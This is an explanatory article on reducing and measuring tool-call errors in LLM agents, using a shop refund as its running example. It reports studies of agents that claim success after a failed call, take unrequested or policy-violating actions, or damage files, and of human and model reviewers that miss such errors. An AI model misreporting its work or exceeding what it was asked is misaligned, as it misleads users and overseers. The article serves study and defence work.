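The two probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00, but Ke and colleagues trained them only on requests that the model got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight. Requests with mixed results are probably harder to classify. Random sets of neurons of the same size, spread across the same layers, detected errors almost as well as the selected neurons, although the paper's title suggests that particular neurons are responsible. The choice of neurons did matter for steering.

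### Hallucination escape

All these methods learn from a particular set of tools. Qi and colleagues tested what happens when the tools change. They took about 1,000 requests from two public benchmarks and paired each request with six versions of the tool list, all of which included a tool that could do the job. For example, they renamed `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup` and kept its description the same.

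They applied five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B, using only the standard version for training or calibration. The methods were Relign, LinSteer, PRISMS, Gorilla's training method and PALADIN, which trains a model on examples of recovery from tool failures. The table gives percentage error rates for two of the five methods on Llama and for an unmodified GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Change to the tool list | Llama | Llama with Relign | Llama with PRISMS | GPT-6.1 Sol |
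|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 22.7 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| Equivalent tool with another name | 50.4 | 55.2 | 53.3 | 19.6 |
| Reworded description | 31.5 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 9.1 |
| New argument names | 46.1 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 20.2 |
| New name, description and argument names | 59.6 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 28.4 |
| Extra tools with similar names | 38.0 | 41.3 | 40.1 | 13.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 42.4 | 41.7 | 15.8 |

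The rows with new argument names also count argument errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Qwen behaved much like Llama. Its selection errors rose from 19.4% to 47.5% when the correct tool was renamed. Selection errors also rose sharply after a renaming for GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the four strong models mentioned earlier. The researchers ran all four without their thinking modes, so the figures may be different with reasoning on.

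Each of the five methods reduced errors on the standard list, by 5.8 to 10.3 percentage points, but none lowered the average across the six versions. Qi and colleagues call it hallucination escape when a method reduces errors in one configuration but increases them in another, without lowering the average. For PRISMS, the increase in the average was too small to distinguish from zero.

That average gives the standard list only one sixth of the weight. Relign cut Llama's errors by 8.1 points on the standard list and raised them by about 2.8 points on average on the other five. It would therefore reduce total errors in any system where more than about a quarter of requests use the tools as they were in training. A team that rarely changes its tools could still benefit if it retrains the model after each change.

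Fixing some errors also caused others when the tools stayed the same. The researchers wrote 120 pairs of related questions, such as one asking for the capital of Brazil and one asking for its largest city. The two questions in each pair needed different tools. When a method fixed an error on one question, it introduced an error on the other question 37% to 50% of the time. Total errors across all pairs still fell by 9% to 18%.

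A sixth method, RoTTuning, trains the model on altered tool and argument names. It did lower the average, by 5.6 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen, but it increased errors with reworded descriptions and with similar tools, which its training did not include. Developers who fine-tune a model should probably include all these variations in the training data.

### A learned preference for certain tools

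Qi and colleagues' explanation is that models expect certain tools before they read the list of available tools. To measure this, they removed the list, had each model answer each request ten times, and defined preference strength as the share of answers that called the most common tool. If seven of ten answers to a refund request call `refund_order`, the preference strength is 0.7. The average ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across six models.

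When the tool list matched the preference, Llama chose wrongly in about 5% or 6% of cases, however strong the preference was. When the list offered an equivalent tool under another name, its error rate rose from 18.3% for the weakest fifth of preferences to 79.0% for the strongest.

All five methods made the preferences stronger, and those that strengthened them most also raised the average error rate most. Ten combinations of method and model are too few to prove a cause, but the researchers also ran a more direct test by splitting LinSteer's steering vector for Llama into a part that pointed along the preference and a remainder. The remainder alone kept 4.7 of the 7.6 points gained on the standard list and lowered the average error rate by 0.5 points, whereas the full vector raised it by 0.7. This is the strongest evidence for their account, although it covers only one method on one model.

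### EscapeGuard

EscapeGuard, the team's own method, increases the model's attention to the current tool definitions when they conflict with the model's preference. Attention is the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens before it generates the next one. The model gives each earlier token j a score z_ij for the new position i, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one.

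1. A probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and estimates the probability P that the tool list conflicts with the model's preference.
2. If P is no higher than a threshold τ, EscapeGuard changes nothing.
3. If P is higher, it adds a bonus to the score of every token in the relevant definitions, S. While the model chooses a tool, S contains all the tools' names and descriptions. While the model writes the arguments, S contains the chosen tool's schema.

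In words, the new score is the old score plus a maximum bonus, scaled by how far the conflict estimate exceeds the threshold. In symbols, for j in S and P > τ:

z′_ij = z_ij + λ × (P − τ) / (1 − τ)

All other scores stay the same. The team set τ to 0.6 and the maximum bonus λ to 1.8. If P is 0.8, the bonus is 1.8 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.9. Softmax uses exponentials, so this bonus multiplies the weight of each token in the definitions by e^0.9, or about 2.5, relative to the tokens outside them.

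For Llama, selection errors fell from 22.7% to 7.5% on the standard list and from 50.4% to 8.6% with the renamed tool. The average across all six versions fell from 41.4% to 17.2% for Llama and from 38.7% to 15.6% for Qwen. The method added 4% to 6% to the running time. It also reduced Llama's wrong calls from 41.3% to 29.6% on RelyToolBench tasks where no suitable tool was available.

Qi and colleagues list several limits. They made controlled changes to lists of at most ten tools, and did not measure escape in longer conversations, with larger collections of tools, or when tools change during use. EscapeGuard helped less when tools were similar, perhaps because the extra attention also went to the wrong ones. Each new version of a model needs a new probe, which takes 15 to 25 minutes to train.

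The researchers also can't fully rule out that the probe partly detects unfamiliar wording instead of a conflict. When they changed a tool's name to one that still matched the model's preference, the Llama probe could tell the new version from the original 62% of the time, compared with 87% when the new name conflicted with that preference.

### Why wrong values remain

EscapeGuard hardly changed the values that models wrote. On four benchmarks, it cut Llama's argument-name errors from 8.7% to 3.5%, but errors under valid argument names fell only from 7.3% to 6.5%. Across six models, those errors fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. They include both wrong values and schema violations, such as a missing required argument or a value of the wrong type.

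In a further test, the researchers separated the two by keeping each tool's name but changing the form of its inputs, for example splitting a date into three numbers or replacing Celsius with Fahrenheit.

| Type of error | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unavailable tool | 24.6% → 8.7% | 21.2% → 7.1% |
| Unknown argument name | 11.2% → 5.0% | 10.4% → 4.3% |
| Schema violation | 19.4% → 10.3% | 18.1% → 9.1% |
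| Wrong value | 12.8% → 12.1% | 12.1% → 11.5% |

This is probably because a tool's definition contains its name, argument names and required types, but usually not the right value. For the lamp refund, the 60 is in the order record, so extra attention to the tool's definition won't help the model find it. Unit changes left the most errors because the model had to convert a value as well as read the new schema.

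The other steering methods had the same weakness. Wu and colleagues tried and failed to control an argument's value. Ke and colleagues could detect wrong values fairly well (AUROC 0.86 to 0.90), but steering in either direction had no effect on them. PRISMS therefore only flags such a call and leaves other software to block it or have the model rewrite it.

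## Checking calls in code before and after they run

Training and steering leave most wrong values uncorrected. Software between the model and the tool can compare a call with the records and with what the customer wrote before the call runs. After the call runs, the software can check that it did what it should have done.

The table lists the checks in the order they run. Those that take the least effort come first, so nobody has to review a call that code can reject. A dash means the check doesn't catch the error.

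| Check | Unknown tool or wrong form | Record that doesn't exist | 240 dollars for the lamp | 60 dollars for the vase | Same refund twice | False report of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and schema | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Existence of the record | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Business rule | – | – | yes | – | usually | – |
| Source of each argument | – | usually | yes | sometimes | – | – |
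| Dry run and human approval | – | usually | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | – |
| Key against duplicates | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Reading the record back | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

Reversal isn't in the table because it repairs errors that something else has found.

### Names, records and rules

The harness looks up the tool's name in its register and compares the arguments with the schema. This takes almost no time and catches a call to an unregistered tool, such as `cancel_order`, or an amount written as text. Constrained decoding should already have prevented such calls, but the check also covers clients that don't use it.

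Code then looks up each identifier in the live records. One query would have caught BOND-1 at Siemens. The lookup must also check ownership, because an order number can exist but belong to another customer. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls, describes an identifier that links one call to the next as "a name, not a capability". A server that knows who is calling should check whether that caller may use the identifier on every call.

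Checking business rules also requires facts from the records. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of guardrails for tool calls, reads these facts from the tool's own database just before the call. The model therefore can't satisfy a rule by setting an argument such as `explicitly_confirmed=True` to claim that the customer has approved.

The shop could limit refunds by order or by item:

order limit: amount ≤ order total − earlier refunds on the order

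item limit: amount ≤ item price − earlier refunds on the item

With no earlier refunds on order 88213, the three calls from the first section give these results:

| Call | Type check | Order limit | Item limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, 60 dollars (correct) | pass | 60 ≤ 240, pass | 60 ≤ 60, pass |
| Lamp, 240 dollars | pass | 240 ≤ 240, pass | 240 ≤ 60, fail |
| Vase, 60 dollars | pass | 60 ≤ 240, pass | 60 ≤ 60, pass |

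The item limit requires one more query than the order limit but prevents the larger loss. However, a rule catches only the errors its developer anticipated, and it can block a fair exception, such as refunding the postage along with the lamp.

The MCP specification recommends passing business-rule errors back to the model so that it can correct the call. These errors need careful wording. "The limit for this item is 60 dollars" helps with the broken lamp, but if the customer is owed only 20 dollars for a scratch, the same message may lead the model to try 60.

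### Recording where each value came from

A source check tests the origin of each argument. The harness can't attach a label to a value and follow it through the model. *PACE* (2026), a system for tracking sources, covers only a narrow range of cases for this reason. The harness usually has to work backwards from the finished call:

1. It records each value that enters the conversation, along with its origin. The lamp's 60 dollars might get the label `LAMP-1.price`, and the 240 dollars `order.total`.
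2. When the model proposes a call, the harness looks for each argument among the recorded values.
3. It compares the origin with the allowed source for that parameter.
4. It refuses a state-changing call if any argument lacks an allowed source. It can let a search go ahead, since a wrong search does little harm.

The hard part is matching each argument value to its source. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* first looks for exact matches in the user's words and trusted constants, then in fields of earlier tool results. If a value is clearly a transformation of known values, it gets the merged labels of all its sources. For example, a refund of 180 dollars for the lamp and the rug would carry the labels of both prices. If the origin is still unclear and the argument determines whom or what the call affects, the method treats the value as untrusted. A language model classifies the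 other unclear values, and the method assigns a cautious label if the classification is uncertain.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence against attacks, treats a value of unknown origin as if an attacker had supplied it. This also works for values the model made up by mistake, because they have no recorded origin either.

The allowed source for the refund must be the price of the item named in the same call, which rules out the 240. The harness can't rely on the number alone, because 60 matches both the lamp and the vase.

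Source checks don't suit text that the model is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. Developers also have to declare which parameters need a source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested software that inferred which parameters need one, using 150 arguments of third-party tools. The software missed 25.9% of the arguments that determined the target or authority of a call.

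### When both values are genuine

The vase refund also passes the source check, because VASE-1 comes from the order record, which is an allowed source for an item code. The check confirms that the shop sold this customer a vase, but the customer was writing about a lamp.

Ameur and colleagues tested this kind of error with 50 calls. In one, the user asks to send a summary to their manager, and the model picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check that looked only at where the arguments came from let all 50 calls run. They present the work as security research, but a model can make this mistake without an attacker.

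IntentFlow compares each call with the user's request. A model turns the request into a list of what the user authorised, and code uses a hand-written directory to translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. In testing, IntentFlow blocked all 50 wrong calls and ran all 50 legitimate ones. A simpler rule, which accepted a value only if it appeared word for word in the request, also blocked every wrong call but refused 16 of the 50 legitimate ones.

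The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers supplied the correct list of authorised values instead of having a model extract it. At the shop, code could match "lamp" with the item names on the order and refuse a call that names the vase. If the order contained two lamps, or the customer wrote only "it arrived broken", the harness would have to ask the customer which item they meant.

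She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, use a language model for more of this work. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks only tools that change something, and does so in three stages:

1. Does the tool suit the step that the agent is working on?
2. Can each argument that should have a source be traced to one, and does the whole call accomplish the step?
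3. Does the context support more than one action? The checking model answers this without seeing the proposed call, so that it doesn't simply justify it.

The researchers compared this with asking a model directly whether a call was acceptable, and averaged the results over 11 models.

| Test | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed, mostly vague requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
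| Faulty runs missed, ordinary office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Sound runs interrupted, mostly vague requests | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, office tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The third row covers only 34 runs, so the small increase may be due to chance. The checks cost about 1.1 cents per run on average with four commercial models, which is cheap for checking a refund. They took 2.9 seconds with one fast model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own machine.

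The office tasks better indicate how the system would handle the vase case, and it still missed almost a fifth of the faulty runs on those tasks. It also doesn't check whether the agent's plan is correct. If the plan is to refund the lamp, stage 2 should reject VASE-1. But if the agent has misread the message and plans to refund the vase, the call matches the plan and stage 2 has no mismatch to detect.

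### Dry runs

A dry run reports what a call would change without making the change. For the wrong refund, it would report "vase refunded, lamp not refunded". Dry runs are most useful when the effect isn't clear from the command itself, as with the script that gave 883 photographs the same name. A dry run only catches a mistake if code or a person checks the result.

To preview calls, developers have to write a version of each tool that stops before it saves anything. The call or the records could also change between the preview and the real run. IntentFlow guards against a changed call by comparing a hash, or short fingerprint, of the approved call with that of the call about to run. *LEANGUARD* ties a confirmation to the exact call and the current version of the records, and accepts it only once. In April 2026, a standard method for such preflight checks was still a draft proposal in the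 Model Context Protocol project.

### How well people review calls

Customers know which item broke, so their confirmation can catch the vase. The evidence suggests that many would approve it anyway.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed every action separately spent about eight seconds on each and approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions (40.3%).

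Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, because nothing real was at stake and a user may welcome some unrequested actions. For example, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. It is harder to explain why 35% approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. In a second group, a model handled eight actions itself and passed the other ten to participants, who approved 46.1% of the unrequested ones. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

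In the earlier cost example, asking about every call cost 5,000 dollars and never asking cost 8,000, assuming customers caught every mistake when asked. If they instead approved 40% of the 200 wrong calls, 80 would go through at 40 dollars each, raising the cost of always asking to 8,200 dollars. The shop would do better to ask only about calls that code can't settle, such as an order with two lamps.

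### What an approval screen must show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

A prompt that reads `issue_refund("88213", "VASE-1", 60)` has the same fault. A better screen for the wrong refund would look like this:

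```
You wrote:    "The lamp arrived broken."
Refund:       Blue vase [picture], 60 dollars
Paid to:      Card ending 4417
Afterwards:   Vase refunded. Lamp not refunded.

[Refund the vase]    [Wrong item]
```

The customer's words appear next to the effect, so the mismatch is visible without looking anything up. The button names the item, which a button labeled "OK" would not. Code should fill in every line from the records and the dry run, because the model could repeat its mistake in a summary and describe the vase as a lamp. The screen should also show when an action can't be undone.

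People can miss errors even with a good screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed the defects. Both studies used more complicated work than a refund. The shop's screen should do better because a person can compare "lamp" with "vase" in a second, but the shop needs to test it with deliberate mistakes.

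### A second model as reviewer

Using a second model to review calls avoids the fatigue that human reviewers can develop from repeated approval prompts, but the second model may make the same mistake as the first. If it misses 10% of wrong calls at random, 20 out of 200 get through. But if half of the 200 are wrong because both models' contexts lack the same record, and the reviewer approves all of those and misses 10% of the rest, 110 get through.

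Ma and colleagues tested a similar case by placing the correct value beyond the point where the reviewing model's input was cut off and leaving a wrong value in view. All four models tended to rate the visible wrong value above the hidden correct one, with AUROCs of 0.27 to 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Three of the models recovered almost completely when given the full history. In a second setup, a separate model read the full history and wrote down the expected value before receiving the proposed one. With this reference, all four reviewers scored above 0.98 on the same test, and those tested on three ordinary benchmarks also improved. A reviewer should therefore get the original records and an expected value worked out independently of the call.

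Reviewers also spoil correct calls. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, report that their best reviewer, o3-mini, corrected 36.8% of GPT-4o's errors but introduced errors into 11.7% of its correct responses. If e is the share of calls that are wrong, review improves accuracy only when:

e × 36.8 > (1 − e) × 11.7

This requires e to be above 24%. GPT-4o got about 91% of the benchmark's ordinary tool tasks right, so review at these rates should have cut its accuracy to about 84%. The reported accuracy with o3-mini was 91.8%, so these rates can't apply to those tasks. A developer should measure both rates on live traffic.

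In the same team's customer-service tests, adding a reviewer raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from telecom tasks, while the success rate on retail tasks fell slightly, from 62.9% to 62.6%. Policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of failures and argument errors rose from 16% to 18%, so the reviewer was better at catching skipped steps than wrong values.

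*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured where review helps by randomly sending half of an agent's proposed calls to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. In a simulated shop, review helped a GPT-5 nano agent with both reading and writing calls. For Claude Haiku 5.5, review made almost no difference to reading calls overall, but it helped with those that retrieved account details. Both agents are small models, and the researchers compared many groups without correcting for chance findings. Still, a shop could run the same experiment and pay for review only where it helps.

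Models review finished work less reliably than these results might suggest. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding models whether completed code was correct, and the models answered correctly 53% of the time. In a separate experiment, agents completed 51% of chains of 20 requests, and 59% when they were told that hidden tests had failed and allowed one repair each time. For a refund, the equivalent of those tests is a comparison with the shop's records.

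### Running the call once

Suppose the correct refund for the lamp passes every check, but the payment service doesn't respond in time. Oracle, which sells workflow software, warns that a "timeout is not a rollback". The refund may have gone through, failed or still be in progress. If the model tries again, the customer may be refunded twice and receive 120 dollars.

An idempotency key prevents a retry from paying the same refund twice. The harness creates a unique key for the approved refund and sends it with every attempt. The payment service stores the key with the outcome, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored outcome instead of paying again. The harness has to create the key, because a model might write a new one for each attempt. *LEANGUARD* also records a reservation before the tool runs, so that a single-use operation can't repeat while its outcome is unknown.

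The item limit would also catch many duplicates, but only after the first refund is in the records. The key works before then if the payment service supports it. It doesn't prevent a wrong refund, but it does keep that refund from being issued more than once.

MCP leaves it to developers to make repeated calls safe. Since July 2026, a tool can pause a call to ask for missing information, and the client then sends the original call again with the answer. TinyFish's *The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask* points out that this is a retry, and cites guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency. A developer can label a tool idempotent, which Outreach's *Tool Annotations* defines as meaning that repeated calls have "no additional effect", but the label doesn't guarantee that the tool behaves that way.

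### Reading back and reversing

After the call, the harness should fetch the refund from the shop's records and compare its item, amount and status with the call. This takes one query, or several if the records take time to update. The check shows whether the refund went through after a timeout, and it prevents the model from reporting a failed refund as successful. The query has to look where the change should appear. Gemini CLI failed to do this when it listed the old folder.

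Reading the record back doesn't catch the mistake with the vase, because the record will match what the call requested. Someone may notice weeks later, when the customer asks why the lamp is still listed as paid for. They can then find the step that failed if there is a log of each call, its sources and its approval. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, distinguishes failures that began in the evidence, tool use, the agent's memory or its later reasoning.

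The vase error is easy to correct, since the customer received the right sum and the shop only has to change the item code. Recovering an overpayment of 180 dollars is harder, because the customer may have spent it. Oracle recommends defining a compensating action for each step that changes something, such as releasing reserved stock or cancelling a queued payment. Developers have to write and test each one, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone. Holding each refund for an hour can take less work, because the shop can simply cancel a wrong one during that time, but every customer waits longer for the money.

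### What current guidance asks for

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 requires servers to validate all tool inputs, control access and limit how often clients call a tool. For clients, the applications that connect a model to those servers, it mostly makes recommendations. Clients should ask users to confirm sensitive operations, show users the inputs before a call, validate results, set time limits and keep a log. A person should always be able to refuse a call. Its list of security measures doesn't include source checks, keys to prevent duplicates or reading records back.

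MCP also lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) suggests that clients could run read-only tools from trusted servers automatically and ask before running destructive ones. Under the specification, clients should not rely on labels from untrusted servers. Generating the labels automatically is also risky. When Yan had a model classify tools from their descriptions, a ban on one category of action failed to block 14% of the tools in that category.

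OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. One of them, tool misuse, can happen without an attacker. The security company Aikido says an ambiguous prompt can be enough to make an agent call a tool with destructive parameters or combine tools in an unexpected sequence. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* adds that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

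NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its aims as industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity, with guidelines to come later. The law firm Pillsbury describes a related request for information from companies on human supervision, escalation, access controls and logging, with answers due by 9 March. The request doesn't specify which checks developers should build.

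## Measuring the errors that remain

Even with every check in place, some wrong refunds will get through. To find out how many, the shop has to test the whole system, including the harness. The result depends on what the test counts as a success.

### Three levels of test

A format test checks that each call names a real tool and fits its schema. A reference test compares the agent's calls with correct calls a developer wrote in advance. A record test compares the database after the conversation with the records a correct run would leave.

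In the five runs below, the customer should get 60 dollars back for the lamp. The reference lists an identity check, a lookup by order number and the refund.

| What the agent did | Format test | Reference test | Record test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded 240 dollars | pass | fail | fail |
| Made the right calls, but the payment service was down | pass | pass | fail |
| Found the order by email address, then refunded 60 dollars | pass | fail | pass |
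| Refunded 60 dollars without the identity check | pass | fail | pass |
| Refunded 60 dollars but told the customer to expect 240 | pass | pass | pass |

The format test passes all five, although only the run that used the email address went right from start to finish.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from the Gorilla project, relies heavily on reference tests. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), its code breaks each call into its parts and compares them with a reference call. No model has to judge the result, so the test takes little compute and is repeatable. It works well for a single call with one right answer, but it is too strict when an agent can reach the same result in several ways. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel request where an agent might read the support ticket first, skip a redundant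 lookup or repeat one after a temporary error, all of which would fail a test that prescribes the order of calls.

### How ThinkingBox-Bench works

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe the record test behind the hotel approval example. ThinkingBox-Bench has 507 business tasks, and each model attempts every task 20 times. One task, a request for a quiet hotel room, runs like this:

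1. Code starts a fresh set of tools and loads the initial records. The booking has no special requests, and a support ticket is open.
2. The simulated user sends a fixed opening message. After that, GPT-5.4-mini plays the user. It has the booking reference and the room preference, with instructions to give them only if the agent asks.
3. The agent talks to the user and calls tools until it ends the conversation or reaches a limit, such as ten follow-up messages from the user.
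4. Code compares the final database with the expected one. The booking must contain the request, and the ticket must be marked as solved with the right resolution.
5. GPT-5.4-mini answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message: did it explain that the hotel can't guarantee the preference? Only 30 of the 507 tasks include a question like this.
6. Code shuts down the tools, so the next attempt starts from the same records.

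If each check c scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the verdict V on a run with m checks is their product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

A single failed check makes V zero. A run that adds the quiet room but also changes another booking therefore fails.

The benchmark covers online retail (98 tasks), travel (104), car insurance (100), IT support at a bank (104), and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm (101). Retail tasks require 4.4 actions on average and travel tasks 8.8, and in travel the agent also has to follow a 3,684-word policy. The team based the workflows on confidential business cases but invented the customers, employees and records. It also excluded requests with more than one defensible outcome, so the benchmark leaves out some of the ambiguity of real work.

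The simulated user can hallucinate too. Two judge models examined 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.33% as containing a contradiction or an unsupported claim that mattered to the task. Two people then reviewed 60 of the flagged replies. One confirmed 32 and the other 30, so the true rate may be closer to 3%. Both reviewers agreed with the judges on all 60 unflagged replies they checked, but a sample that small is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6% among unflagged replies.

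The share of flagged replies varied by agent, from 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.88% in those with GPT-5.2. Some agents may therefore have failed more runs than others because the user gave them false information.

### Failures that look finished

In a comparison of 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs (66%) failed. Several of the models were weak, so this rate doesn't describe current frontier models. The share of failures that a developer could have spotted without checking the records is a more useful measure.

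Li and colleagues counted a failed run as apparently complete if it met three conditions: the agent ended with a final message and no question, it had called at least one state-changing tool, and the last tool result contained no explicit error. By this standard, 53,697 of the failures (67.24%) looked complete from the transcript and the log of calls. The records showed what had gone wrong:

| Problem in the records | Share of failed runs |
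|---|---|
| A field held a wrong value | 77.61% |
| The agent made a change nobody requested | 43.30% |
| A required change was missing | 25.36% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one run can have several problems.

These figures also give a minimum failure rate for complete-looking runs from this group of models. The other 41,827 runs passed. Even if all of them looked complete, failures would make up 53,697 of 95,524 complete-looking runs, or 56%.

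The researchers also gave each failed run one main label. "Tool usage" accounted for 79.9% of failures on average, 96.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The label covers any run in which the agent met a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup and did not recover, so these percentages are not hallucination rates. It also takes priority over the other labels, so a run that also fits other categories counts only as tool usage.

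One such run does contain a hallucination. An employee asked for more access to an internal system, and the tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access. The agent then wrote that it had updated the access, which is a fabricated result under the definitions used here. If the agent had openly given up after the error, the run would have received the same label, even though the agent would have invented nothing.

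The label "wrong state update" can also apply when the agent has invented nothing. In one run, the agent read that an insurance customer had already used both payment extensions allowed in a year, then granted a third. To measure hallucination, an auditor has to compare each argument and statement with its source.

### Why average success doesn't predict repeated success

Each model attempted each task 20 times. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and pass^20 is the share of tasks on which all 20 attempts succeeded. The table combines results from the paper with those from Microsoft's later post, which added Claude Opus 5.5. The cost shown is the cost of running the model on the whole benchmark, divided by the number of tasks it passed every time.

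| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Cost per such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.16% | 241 (47.5%) | $7.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 (47.5%) | $13.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 (25.2%) | $6.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 (16.2%) | $9.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 (45.6%) | $7.45 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 (13.4%) | $20.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 (7.5%) | $24.36 |

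GPT-6 Astra has a lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4 but passed far more tasks every time. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and a model always passes one and passes the other 30% of the time. Its average is 65%. The chance of passing a randomly chosen task 20 times in a row is:

(1²⁰ + 0.3²⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.5

If the model instead passed both tasks 65% of the time, the average would be the same, but the chance of 20 successes would be:

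0.65²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

The average doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time or at random. GPT-6 Astra's failures are closer to the first pattern. It never passed 147 tasks, always passed 231 and had mixed results on 129. GPT-5.4 never passed 45 but had mixed results on 334.

A shop can send a request to a person if it always fails, but a request that worked in testing and fails with the next customer is harder to plan for. GPT-5.4 may be the better choice when someone reviews every result, because it solves more tasks at least once. GPT-6 Astra's record is better suited to unsupervised refunds, as long as the shop can recognise the requests that the model gets wrong.

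Success also varied by type of business. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 80.97% of attempts in retail and 54.28% in travel. The older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.62% in retail but only 8.30% in car insurance, so a good score in one business may not carry over to another.

The two sources estimate pass^20 differently. If a model passes a task C times in 20 attempts, the estimates are:

strict share = share of tasks with C = 20

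plug-in estimate = average of (C/20)²⁰ over all tasks

A task with 19 passes adds nothing to the strict share, but it adds 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36 of a task, to the plug-in estimate. Microsoft's post and the table above use the strict share. The paper says it uses the plug-in estimate, which raises GPT-5.4 from 25.25% to 30.62% and GPT-6 Astra from 45.56% to 46.89%. But its 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 is exactly the strict share, 241 out of 507. The model had mixed results on 160 other tasks, which would normally raise the plug-in estimate above the strict share, so the paper probably mixes the two methods, a problem the task counts avoid.

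A model that passes a task 97% of the time has a 54% chance of passing it 20 times in a row, so 20 straight successes don't guarantee that it will pass the next time.

### Training on the same checks

The verdict on a run is 1 or 0, so it can also serve as a reward in training. Microsoft used it to train Qwen3.8-27B with group relative policy optimisation, the method from The Reasoning Trap. This method compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail. Microsoft therefore estimated the untrained model's success rate on each candidate task and kept 187 tasks, none of them from the benchmark, whose rate was probably between 8% and 90%.

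After 50 training steps, the number of tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, and pass@1 rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. The number of tasks it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446, so the model became more consistent without solving a wider range of tasks. The fall may be due to chance, since a model that passes a task 5% of the time will fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time.

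This is a large improvement for a fairly small model, but the training tasks used the same framework, task style and grading method as the benchmark. Microsoft hasn't measured whether the gains carry over to unrelated systems. Such training also rewards only what the checks cover. On 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks, the checks don't cover what the agent tells the customer, so a reward built the same way doesn't train the model to describe its work truthfully.

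### What correct records can hide

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined how agents reached the right result. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. GPT-5 then judged each run on questions such as these:

- Did the agent follow the company's policy and describe it correctly?
- Did it report the data accurately?
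- Had it done what it claimed to have done?
- Did it respect the user's wishes and answer their questions?

Between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes failed on at least one of these points. When the researchers excluded those runs, no model succeeded on all four attempts for more than 24% of tasks. One of the three models under test did the judging, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the researchers also analysed 131 cases by hand and found real differences between the models. For example, most of Kimi's violations concerned policy.

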